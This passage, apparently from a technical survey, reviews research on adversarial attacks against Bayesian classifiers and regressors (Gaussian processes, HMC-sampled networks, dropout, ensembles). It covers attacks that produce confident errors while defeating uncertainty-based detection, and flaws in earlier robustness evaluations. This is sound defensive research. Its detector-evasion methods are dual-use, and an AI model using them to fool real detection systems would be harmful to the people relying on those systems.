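Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the wrong class, and uncertainty is the variance. The altered input may be no more uncertain than the original. If so, any upper limit on uncertainty that accepts the original also accepts the altered input, so the defender can't fix this by choosing a better threshold.

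They expected the problem to be hard to solve directly on a Bayesian neural network, whose uncertainty changes abruptly from one input to the next, so they solved it on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty is smooth. They used L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimizer that keeps each variable within set limits. For each of five tasks, they trained a small classifier on 750 examples. The tasks were spam detection and telling apart two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of items from Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

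The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped just short of the limit, at about 0.948. For three tasks, Grosse and colleagues compared it with an attack that had to meet only the confidence condition:

| Task | Average change per feature, confidence only | Average change per feature, both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MNIST, 1 against 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
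| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

Keeping the uncertainty low barely made the attack harder. On Fashion MNIST, the attack needed changes of 0.019 for the sandals and sneakers task and 0.194 for the trousers and ankle boots task. The larger change is big enough to see, but almost all the example pictures still looked like the originals.

The two conditions are compatible because lower variance makes high confidence easier to reach, so an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer benefits from moving to an input where the variance is low. As Grosse and colleagues noted in 2017, any variance in the function's value moves the averaged probability towards one half. If the S-shaped curve is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the averaged probability is Φ(m / √(1 + v)), where m and v are the mean and variance of the function's value. With a mean of 2.33, the probability is 0.88 when the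 variance is 3 and 0.95 when it is 1.

The 2018 study then tested the altered inputs on models that had not been used to create them. Another Gaussian process classifier, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network all became much less accurate. For comparison, the study used Carlini and Wagner's attack, built against the ordinary network and set to produce confident errors that would transfer to other models. Those images fooled the other models less often, and the Bayesian network was highly uncertain about most of the images it got wrong, as a defender would want.

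The pattern reversed on the inputs built against the Gaussian process. The Bayesian network was confident about many inputs that it misclassified and unsure about some that it classified correctly. Grosse and colleagues concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar features for uncertainty, so uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. They show the reversal in histograms without giving a rate, and every task had only two classes, so it is unclear how often low uncertainty transfers in larger problems. Still, keeping a Bayesian network secret may not protect its uncertainty estimate, because an attacker can build inputs using a small, smooth substitute.

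### Moving any quantity the model predicts

The sampling-based attack of Arce and colleagues covers regression as well as classification, and it has two forms. In the first, the attacker picks a function g(x, y) of the input and outcome, and a target value G* for its average. The predicted average at an altered input x′ is

μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)]

taken over both the posterior for the parameters γ and the outcome y. Choosing g = y gives the predicted mean, and other choices give the probability of a class or the expected profit from a decision. The attacker minimizes J(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − G*‖² while keeping x′ within a distance ε of the original. For a single quantity, the gradient is

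∇J(x′) = 2 (μ(x′) − G*) ∇μ(x′)

The first factor is how far the prediction is from the target, and the second is how the prediction changes with the input. Both are averages over the posterior, so the attacker must estimate them from samples. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two estimates are uncorrelated, so the method draws a separate set of samples for each factor.

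Using the same posterior draw for both factors of the gradient biases the estimate. Suppose the model is y = γx′ without noise, and the posterior gives γ = 1 and γ = 3 equal probability. The predicted mean is 2x′, so an attacker who wants a prediction of 2 should stop at x′ = 1, where the gradient is zero. With one draw of γ for both factors, the estimate there is 2(1 − 2)(1) = −2 half the time and 2(3 − 2)(3) = 6 the other half, an average of 2, and the search settles around x′ = 0.8 instead. With separate draws, the average is zero and the search settles at x′ = 1. Using a larger set of samples for both factors reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

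The second form, described earlier, steers the whole predictive distribution towards a target. Arce and colleagues measure the gap to the target π_A by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Its gradient is

−E[ E_γ[∇p(y | x′, γ)] / E_γ[p(y | x′, γ)] ]

where the outer average is over outcomes y drawn from the target. Separate samples are not enough here, because one over an estimated average is itself a biased estimate of one over the true average. Arce and colleagues get round this with multilevel Monte Carlo. They write the exact value as a rough estimate from a few samples plus an endless series of corrections, each of which comes from doubling the number of samples. The program calculates a few randomly chosen terms of this series and divides each by the probability of choosing it, which makes the result correct on average.

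### Regression with an exact posterior

Bayesian linear regression has an exact posterior when the noise variance σ² is known and the prior on the coefficients is normal. The prediction at x is then normal with mean xᵀμₙ and variance xᵀΛₙ⁻¹x + σ², where μₙ and Λₙ are the posterior mean and precision matrix of the coefficients. The most effective attack on the predictive mean moves x along μₙ, and a perturbation of length ε in that direction shifts the mean by ε‖μₙ‖.

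In one experiment, Arce and colleagues generated 1,000 data points with two independent features, coefficients of −1 and 2 and a noise variance of 1, and used 70 percent of them for training. For a model fitted to such data, ‖μₙ‖ is about 2.24 and the predictive variance is about 1 + ‖x‖²/701. Moving a point by a distance of 1 can therefore shift its prediction by more than two standard deviations. If the point ends up at a distance of 2 from the centre of the data, the standard deviation there is still only 1.003. The attacker doesn't have to lower the uncertainty, because with this much data it hardly responds to the change. (Arce and colleagues report that a change of only 0.2 moved a prediction from −0.5 to 1.9, which does not fit the coefficients they give.)

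They also attacked linear models of three real data sets: the quality of white wines, the heating needs of buildings and house prices in California. The target was twice the average outcome in the training data. Each cell gives the figures for no attack, ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, as root mean squared distances:

| Data | Distance of prediction from the attacker's target | Distance of prediction from the true outcome |
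|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 / 4.07 / 1.39 | 0.90 / 2.04 / 4.75 |
| Energy | 5.96 / 4.94 / 3.52 | 0.80 / 1.38 / 2.90 |
| Housing | 2.27 / 0.36 / 0.025 | 0.80 / 2.31 / 2.37 |

The housing model was the easiest to steer. The smaller change nearly tripled its error, and the larger one brought its predictions almost exactly to the target.

Attacks on the variance alone were less successful. With plentiful data and independent features, the attacker could not quadruple a prediction's variance, because nearly all of it was noise that does not depend on the input. With only ten data points, the attack moved inputs away from the data, where the variance is higher, but an input that started among the data still fell short of the target. With 1,000 points, the attack did raise the variance when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then lie close to a line and a step off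 the line reaches a region with almost no data.

These attacks differ from attacks on images, where the altered picture keeps its true label. A linear model may be right about a house with the altered features, but the prediction is wrong because no such house exists and someone has entered false figures. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) treats this as a severe form of misspecification, in which the outcome still depends on the true input but the model receives an altered one. The uncertainty computed from an exact posterior won't reflect this error if the model doesn't allow for false inputs.

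Arce and colleagues give an example in which a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The agency predicts quality with a Bayesian network of three hidden units, sampled by a self-tuning version of HMC. A change of ε = 0.5 across the 11 measurements, which run from about 0 to 1, raised the expected value of the wine from 1.4 to the target of 3. In a second attack, the target distribution had twice the original mean and four times the variance. With ε = 0.7, the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly zero to more than 0.9, although the claim was false and the predicted variance had also increased. A limit on variance would protect a buyer who cares about that claim only if the limit were tight enough to catch the increase.

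### Digits and letters

Arce and colleagues tested selective prediction on a different kind of model, a network with two hidden layers of ten units. They trained it on MNIST by variational inference, so its posterior was not exact. They gave it MNIST digits and images from notMNIST, a collection of letters from A to J in the same format. None of the network's digit classes is correct for a letter, so its predictions for letters should be uncertain. On clean images they mostly were, with low predictive entropy for digits and higher entropy for letters.

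The attacker tried to erase this difference with attacks on both digits and letters. The attack on digits aimed for a probability of one tenth for every class, while the attack on letters aimed for a confident prediction of any digit. Because every digit is a wrong answer for a letter, lowering the entropy is enough to produce a confident error. Raising the entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters, but at ε = 0.5 even the attack on letters nearly removed the difference. A change of that size, spread over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, is typically less than 2 percent of the range per pixel.

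They also kept the lowest-entropy images from an equal mix of digits and letters and measured accuracy on those. Without an attack, accuracy was high because most of the images kept were digits. Under attack, it fell sharply at every threshold. The network was very small, so the size of the change needed to attack it is weak evidence about larger networks.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

In the wine example, Arce and colleagues also limited what the attacker knew. The unaltered wine started about 1.6 short of the target value of 3, and these were the remaining distances at ε = 0.5:

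| What the attacker lacks | Remaining distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Close to zero, as with full knowledge |
| The four least predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most predictive features | 1.36 |

Hiding the most useful features from the attacker protected the defender a good deal, but hiding the architecture barely helped. In attacks on the whole distribution, too, only the attacker without those features did clearly worse.

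Secrecy worked better in the linear example with two features. An attacker with a different data set from the same source and a different prior did about as well as one with full knowledge for small changes, but much worse beyond ε = 0.3. This attacker could not raise the variance while keeping the mean fixed, whatever the size of the change. That gives a defender limited protection, because an attacker who wants a confident error does not need to raise the variance. Arce and colleagues describe secrecy as only a partial solution.

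### How much of the failure comes from approximation

A better approximation of the posterior makes a Gaussian process classifier harder to fool. Blaas and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a bell curve to the posterior: the Laplace method, which matches it around its peak, and expectation propagation, which fits its overall mean and variance. They measured how much the predicted probability could vary within a neighbourhood of each test point. Expectation propagation was about five times more robust than Laplace on artificial data and on one feature of the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with a smaller advantage on spam. It was also closer to the posterior sampled by HMC, with an average distance of 0.14 against 1.04 on the artificial data, 0.32 against 0.52 on the digits and 0.32 against 0.35 on spam. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues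 (2021) extended the method to regression and again found that robustness increased with the accuracy of the posterior estimate.

Approximation therefore explains only part of the vulnerability. The linear models had exact posteriors, and small changes still moved their predictions a long way. The Gaussian process classifier, which used a far milder approximation than dropout, was confidently wrong about altered digits that still looked like the originals. This partly answers the objection that the linear models only received false figures. Neither model resembles a modern image network, whose posterior has no exact formula. The nearest available test is a network sampled by HMC, and Feng and colleagues found such networks highly susceptible to attack as well.

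## Bayesian neural networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the fairest test of whether a more accurate posterior protects a neural network, because HMC samples from the true posterior if run long enough. Between 2018 and 2022, two groups used HMC experiments, each supported by a theorem, to argue that Bayesian networks resist attack. In 2024, Feng and colleagues traced the most impressive experimental results to faults in the attack code. They accepted the theory, but it applies to networks very different from any that people can train.

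### A network that cannot be fooled

Gal and Smith (2018) proved the broader theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, the same year as their study of dropout detectors. Their network sorts inputs into two classes and outputs p, the probability of class 1. They count a prediction as confident if p is above 1 − ε or below ε, where ε might be 0.1. An adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a slightly altered input that the network confidently puts in a different class from the original. A mistake made without confidence does not count, since the system could abstain.

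The theorem requires two conditions. The invariance condition is that the network labels every training point correctly with probability one, and gives the same answer after any transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a picture sideways. The uncertainty condition is that the mutual information exceeds H(ε), the entropy of a prediction of ε, everywhere except close to a training point or a transformed copy of one. For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.325 nats.

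Gal and Smith explain the invariance condition with two spheres, one inside the other, where a point's class is the sphere it lies on. If rotating the input never changes the network's output, one training point from each sphere is enough, because rotations carry that point to every other point on its sphere. Without such invariances, a model could be safe but useless, meeting the uncertainty condition by rejecting everything except its training data.

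The proof divides all possible inputs into two groups. At a training point the output is exactly 0 or 1, and the output changes continuously, so around each training point there is a ball in which the prediction remains confident and keeps the same label. Inside these balls, the network is confident and right. Outside them, the uncertainty condition applies, and since mutual information I never exceeds predictive entropy,

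H(p) ≥ I > H(ε)

Therefore p lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the prediction is not confident, and no input is left with a prediction that is both confident and wrong.

The proof depends mostly on the uncertainty condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that any such network exists. Continuity guarantees that the balls exist but does not guarantee their size. If a network's output changes steeply, its balls are tiny, and its uncertainty must rise to 0.325 nats within that distance. A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel becomes uncertain far from its data, but with other kernels the uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all. The proof also treats a training point's label as correct throughout its ball, which is wrong if the ball contains an image of the other class.

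### Digits of known density

To test how close HMC comes to meeting the uncertainty condition, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they knew. They used an autoencoder like the one in their dropout study to map the MNIST digits to points in a two-dimensional space, kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and centered a small Gaussian on each. The sum of these Gaussians gave a probability density over the space. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into images, which became the training set.

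Attacks on an ordinary network moved these images to regions of lower density, even while they still looked like the originals. Gal and Smith then measured the mutual information of an HMC network across the map. It was high where the density was low, without the holes they had found in dropout networks. These results support the idea that attacks push images off the manifold and that a good posterior gives such images high uncertainty.

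They also attacked the HMC network with the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD, and compared the damage with that of random noise of the same size:

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
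| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With the larger change, the ordinary network was wrong about nearly every image and almost certain of its answers. The attack did little more damage to the HMC network than noise did, and it left the network more uncertain, as the theorem would predict. (Noise alone, however, changed the HMC network's labels several times as often as the ordinary network's.)

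The attack had two weaknesses. Each step followed the gradient of a single network newly drawn from the posterior, so successive steps could point in different directions. Gal and Smith chose the momentum method partly because it handles noisy gradients, but averaging the gradients of several networks at each step would have given a steadier direction. The attack also targeted only the label and was not designed to lower the uncertainty.

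The map without holes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only images that the autoencoder can generate. These form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. An attacker who changes individual pixels leaves that surface at the first step, and the map does not show how uncertain the network is there.

### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) asked in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* whether an attacker who relies on gradients could find harmful inputs at all. Their answer depends on directions in which the training data never vary.

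Some corner pixels in MNIST are black in every training image, so the data don't constrain how a network responds when one of them is bright. Brightening such a pixel may greatly raise one network's score for a 3 and lower another's by the same amount, even though both networks fit the data equally well. An attacker can exploit either network alone by brightening the pixel. But the posterior gives the two networks the same probability, so their responses cancel when a Bayesian model averages them.

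Carbone and colleagues extended this idea to a curved data manifold in three steps. They considered the limit of infinite data and an overparameterized network, meaning one with far more weights than it needs. In that limit, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold cannot increase the loss, and an attacker has to move away from it. They then showed that every such network has a counterpart that makes the same predictions on the manifold but whose gradient away from it points the opposite way. To build the counterpart, they added a function that is zero on the manifold and slopes as required on either side, which a large enough network can represent. Finally, if the prior does not favour either network, both get the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel:

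E[∇ₓ L(x, w)] = 0, averaged over w drawn from p(w | D)

An attack such as PGD then has no direction to follow, even if every single network in the posterior is vulnerable.

The last step had a gap. Each network has an opposite, but the gradients cancel only if the networks with each gradient have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, described the earlier conclusion as a conjecture and proved a version of it for infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes.

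The new proof uses the formula for a Gaussian process's mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input x and each training input xᵢ. With common kernels, the gradient of each kernel value is a combination of x and xᵢ. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, these gradients lie in it too, so the mean has no slope perpendicular to the subspace. The result holds for any amount of data and for both classification and regression.

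For the radial basis function kernel, the protection extends beyond the gradient to perpendicular moves of any size. If an attacker moves an input a distance d perpendicular to the subspace, every kernel value shrinks by the same factor, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and so does the mean. As d increases, the mean approaches zero without changing sign, and the variance grows. The classifier becomes less confident in its original answer but never switches to a wrong one.

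Bortolussi and colleagues tested the prediction on points from a line in a plane. For a network of 512 hidden units, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 with HMC and 0.123 with ordinary training. The slopes along the line were similar, at 1.20 and 1.53. Making the HMC network wider reduced the slope across the line, as the theory implies. They stress that the gradients cancel only on average and still vary between individual networks.

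### High accuracy under attack

The results on images seemed to confirm the theory. Carbone and colleagues found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they drew more networks from the posterior, and that about 100 networks were enough. They then attacked 500 test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

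| Network and data | Random changes | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Variational, MNIST | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| HMC, Fashion MNIST | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Variational, Fashion MNIST | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random changes did more damage than either attack in three of the four cases. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. But the random changes were within the limits set for PGD, and they fooled the HMC network on 15 percent of the MNIST images. The network's worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 85 percent, and PGD had failed to find damaging changes that random selection found.

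In gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, harmful inputs exist nearby, but the gradient does not lead the attacker to them. The cause can be the model or a mistake in the attack, and in both cases the attack's failure makes the defence look stronger than it is.

A vanishing loss gradient is also poor evidence for a specifically Bayesian effect. A smooth, non-negative loss has zero gradient wherever the loss is zero, so an ordinary network that fitted the data perfectly would also have vanishing loss gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it concerns the gradient of the prediction rather than of the loss.

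Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks of different designs. Among those sampled by HMC, the more accurate ones were also more robust to the fast gradient sign method, while ordinary networks showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The pattern fits the theory, since accurate networks come closer to zero loss. But this test also used a gradient-based attack, so masked gradients could have produced some of the pattern.

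The later paper, by Bortolussi and colleagues, reported smaller numbers. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, PGD failed on 86.4 percent of images for an HMC network, 50.8 percent for a variational one and 33.4 percent for an ordinary one. But the HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91.4 percent against 98.4 percent for the ordinary network.

They also tried ZOO, an attack that uses no gradients from the model. It changes the input slightly, queries the averaged prediction again and estimates the slope from the difference. ZOO was also much less effective against the HMC networks than against ordinary ones, which is the best evidence that the robustness was more than masking. This evidence is not conclusive, because ZOO still works only if the output responds to small changes. If the network's probabilities are so extreme that the computer rounds them to 0 and 1, the difference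 between two queries is zero too.

### Three faults in the attack

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for these experiments and found that the attack was weak for three separate reasons.

The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. A stronger attack would follow the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and two sampled networks give the true class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, so the attack has fooled the first network but not the second. Averaging the loss gradients weights the gradient of each network's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that network gives the true class. The weights are proportional to 0.99 and 0.1, so the network that is already wrong gets most of the weight. With the loss of the averaged prediction, the weights are proportional to p(1 − p), or 0.0099 and 0.09, and the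 network that is still right gets most of the weight.

In the limit Carbone and colleagues studied, all the networks agree on the data, so both methods give the same direction. In practice, networks sampled from a posterior disagree, so the average of their gradients can vanish even when the averaged prediction still has a slope.

The code also applied the softmax function twice, the same error that Feng and colleagues had found in the cats-and-dogs experiment. With ten classes, a second softmax reduces a probability of 1 to 0.23. The loss that the attack tries to increase then varies by at most 1 between a perfect answer and a confidently wrong one, whereas the correct loss has no upper limit.

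The networks also tended to produce very large raw scores, which caused numerical underflow. If one class leads the others by 200, the softmax gives each of the others a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero too. An attack that steps in the direction of the gradient's sign then makes no further progress. This happened for a large share of the images, which helps explain why the HMC network's reported accuracy under PGD was about as high as its accuracy on clean images.

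Feng and colleagues removed the extra softmax, attacked the averaged prediction and divided the raw scores by 100 while building the attack, which turns a lead of 200 into a lead of 2. They then tested the altered images on the original network, without the division. These are the accuracies on MNIST:

| Network | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method, reported | Fast gradient sign method, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
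|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections account for only part of the drop from 97.0 to 2.19 percent. According to their appendix, Feng and colleagues also allowed each pixel to change by 0.3, three times as much as Carbone and colleagues, and ran PGD for 40 steps instead of 15. The table therefore doesn't show how accurate the HMC network would be under a corrected attack at 0.1. The original figure of 97.0 percent is unreliable in any case, because random changes of 0.1 had already lowered accuracy to 85 percent.

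They found similar problems in a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its evaluation attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and its PGD steps were tens of thousands of times larger than the total permitted change. Each step moved the image to the edge of the allowed region, so the attack could not make small improvements. With changes of up to 0.16, correcting the evaluation lowered the measured accuracy from 11.4 to 4.2 percent.

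Feng and colleagues advise researchers to catch such mistakes by watching the size of the gradient throughout the attack and increasing the permitted change until the attack succeeds. A model that withstands very large changes probably has masked gradients, since enough change can turn any picture into something else. They also suggest attacking a single network from the posterior, and trying AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, if PGD fails.

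### A fresh test of four methods

Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks, because correcting someone else's experiment left open whether better-trained networks would do better. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits the functions the networks compute rather than their weights. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, but HMC required too much computation for CIFAR-10.

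The attacker knew everything about the model and could sample from its posterior. Each step of an attack used 10 sampled networks, and the final predictions used 100. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST change is easy to see. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4, more than twice the distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed against dropout. A person could still read most digits after such a change, but a good Bayesian model ought to be highly uncertain about them.

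For small convolutional networks, these were the accuracies before and after a 40-step PGD attack on the label:

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 5.45% |
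| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 8.02% |

The Bayesian networks were slightly easier to fool than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to between 4 and 6 percent for every method. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, though these results varied a lot with the random seed and training settings. They credit Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis with the first such negative result, in which an HMC network and an ordinary one were about equally robust on the same two datasets.

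A Bayesian model could still be useful if it were uncertain about the images it got wrong. Feng and colleagues tested this with selective prediction on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The score was again average selective accuracy, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. They state that a perfect detector would score 87.5, chance would score 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first would score 12.5.

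The upper and lower limits are correct only if accuracy changes in a straight line as the system rejects more images, but it doesn't. After a perfect detector rejects a fraction r of all images, up to one half, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r). Averaging this curve gives limits of about 84.7 and 15.3, so a score near 15 is already a complete failure.

The table shows the scores under PGD+, the paper's two-stage attack on the label and the uncertainty. The last two columns come from a separate test on images outside the network's classes.

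| Method | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion MNIST, PGD+ | MNIST network, disguised clothing | Fashion MNIST network, disguised digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.16 | 41.30 | 47.16 | 45.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.33 | 28.89 | 20.01 | 21.40 |
| Variational inference | 20.28 | 24.92 | 18.03 | 16.81 |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.52 | 24.17 | 15.45 | 15.15 |

Detection scores for the three approximate methods were far below chance, meaning the networks were generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Even plain PGD, which does not target the uncertainty, lowered dropout's score on MNIST to 24.58, slightly below its score under PGD+. The weaker fast gradient sign method left every method's score well above 50, so testing only that attack would have made the detectors appear to work.

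HMC is a partial exception. On MNIST, the attack fooled it about almost every image, but its uncertainty still helped to separate attacked images from clean ones, with an above-chance score of 60.16. On Fashion MNIST it scored 41.30, below chance but well ahead of the other methods. Feng and colleagues summarize the results by saying that all methods fail and come close to the minimum, which leaves out HMC's MNIST result. In their discussion, however, they say that HMC was more robust than the approximate methods on measures that use uncertainty.

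The better posterior therefore seems to have helped with detection, though not with accuracy. How much it helped is uncertain, because 60.16 is only the lowest score that these attacks achieved, and an attack with more steps or more sampled networks might lower the score further. Feng and colleagues did not tune their attacks to bring accuracy to zero, and the second stage of PGD+ lowered the HMC score by only three points, from 63.16.

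They also used only total uncertainty, both as the target of the attack and to reject images, because they had found no advantage in separating out the epistemic part. The comparison they present comes from the cats-and-dogs dropout network. The choice of measure makes no difference once predictive entropy is close to zero, but some entropy evidently remained for HMC on MNIST, so mutual information might have separated the images better or worse.

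### Making clothes look like digits

The last two columns of the table report results for a more common use of Bayesian networks, recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. Half of the images were ordinary test images, and half came from another dataset. The MNIST network, for instance, was also given pictures of clothing. Any digit it assigns to a piece of clothing is wrong, so the system should reject the clothing and keep the digits. Without an attack, all four methods did this almost perfectly on MNIST, scoring about 84.

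Feng and colleagues then used PGD to lower the network's uncertainty about the clothing images, leaving the digits unchanged. As in Arce and colleagues' attack on letters, lowering the uncertainty was enough to produce confident errors. The approximate methods' scores fell to between 15 and 20 on MNIST, meaning they rejected nearly all the real digits before the clothing. HMC's score fell to 47.16, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

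On CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, the three approximate methods all scored about 15.3, the lowest possible score, even though the attack could change each colour value by only 8/255. After the attack, the networks were less uncertain about the house numbers than about the animals and vehicles from their training classes.

Feng and colleagues believe they were the first to demonstrate this failure in Bayesian neural networks. The attacker started with an image entirely unlike the training data, where epistemic uncertainty was high as intended, and removed the uncertainty with a small change. This matters for search in general because the attack does not need to start from an image the network classifies correctly.

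### Where real networks depart from the theorems

These results don't contradict either theorem, because the networks in the experiments didn't meet the conditions. The accuracy figures alone would not be a counterexample to Gal and Smith's theorem, since a wrong label given with low confidence is harmless by their definition. But the selective prediction scores on Fashion MNIST show that the HMC network was often more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, so the uncertainty condition must fail for many inputs that an attacker can reach.

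The invariance condition fails too. Nobody can list every change to a picture that leaves its meaning intact, and no standard network is built to be invariant to all of them. Convolutional networks handle small shifts fairly well, but not arbitrary changes in handwriting. Gal and Smith argue that low error on test images shows that networks capture enough of the relevant invariances in practice. But test error measures only how a network handles natural variation, and an attacker's meaning-preserving changes fall outside it.

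The cancellation theorem applies to infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide, drawn from the exact posterior. Averaging 100 networks cancels their gradients only in part. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, the average is about a tenth as large as a single gradient. The fast gradient sign method is unaffected by this reduction because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Carbone and colleagues recognized that an attack could succeed with a tiny gradient as long as the gradient's signs carried information.

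Real networks also do not reach zero loss. The HMC networks in these studies misclassified between 1 and 9 percent of clean MNIST digits, so moving along the manifold can increase the loss, and the theorem does not guarantee robustness in those directions.

The flat subspace in Bortolussi and colleagues' proof is a severe restriction for images. Handwritten digits vary so much that the smallest flat subspace containing all 60,000 training images leaves out little more than the pixels that are always black. The proof guarantees cancellation for changes to those pixels, but most of the changes an attacker would make lie inside the subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on a curved manifold, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small enough patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. This argument is plausible but gives no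 bound on the slope that remains. That slope may also explain how Grosse and colleagues could attack Gaussian process classifiers of digits so easily, even though a Gaussian process already has the infinite width that the theorem needs.

Even where the cancellation is perfect, the theorem covers only the slope at points on the manifold. It does not rule out harmful inputs a short distance away, or an attack that takes a random step off the manifold and then follows the gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues' plots for a Gaussian process show that the slope is exactly zero on the line of data and clearly nonzero on either side.

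A defender could still blame the sampling, because HMC reaches the true posterior only over a long run and these runs were short. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, each after 20 small steps, and used 10,000 training images to save memory. They report about 96 percent accuracy on MNIST for this setup in their appendix, but 99.26 percent in their main results. Carbone and colleagues took 10 steps per sample on a network with about 1.8 million weights. Such short runs may explore only the area around one solution, a criticism researchers also make of dropout. Feng and colleagues' network had about 100,000 parameters, and they leave open whether HMC would protect a larger one, since sampling it would take a supercomputer.

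## Ensembles of separately trained networks

The members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, so they are less likely than the samples from a short HMC run to stay close to one solution. An attack that exploits the quirks of one network might therefore fail on the others, and their disagreement would reveal the attack.

Predictive entropy and mutual information respond strongly when an attack fools only some of the networks. Suppose there are two classes and five networks, all assigning probability 1 to the correct class, and an attack makes one network assign probability 1 to the wrong class. The average output is then (0.8, 0.2), with a predictive entropy of 0.50 nats. All of this is mutual information, because each network's own output has zero entropy. But if the attack makes all five networks assign probability 1 to the wrong class, both measures are zero, so the ensemble can't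 detect this common-mode error (one that all its members share).

An attacker who has the networks can search directly for an error they all share by following the gradient of the averaged prediction. This is easier in one respect than attacking dropout, because the attack only has to work on five fixed networks. With dropout, the defender draws new networks for each prediction. An attacker who doesn't have the networks has to build the attack on substitutes and hope that it transfers to the real ones.

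### Why different networks make the same mistake

Attacks can transfer because the networks learned from the same data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Training only for accuracy does not penalize the use of these patterns, so separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones.

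For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is "non-robust" in their terms. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

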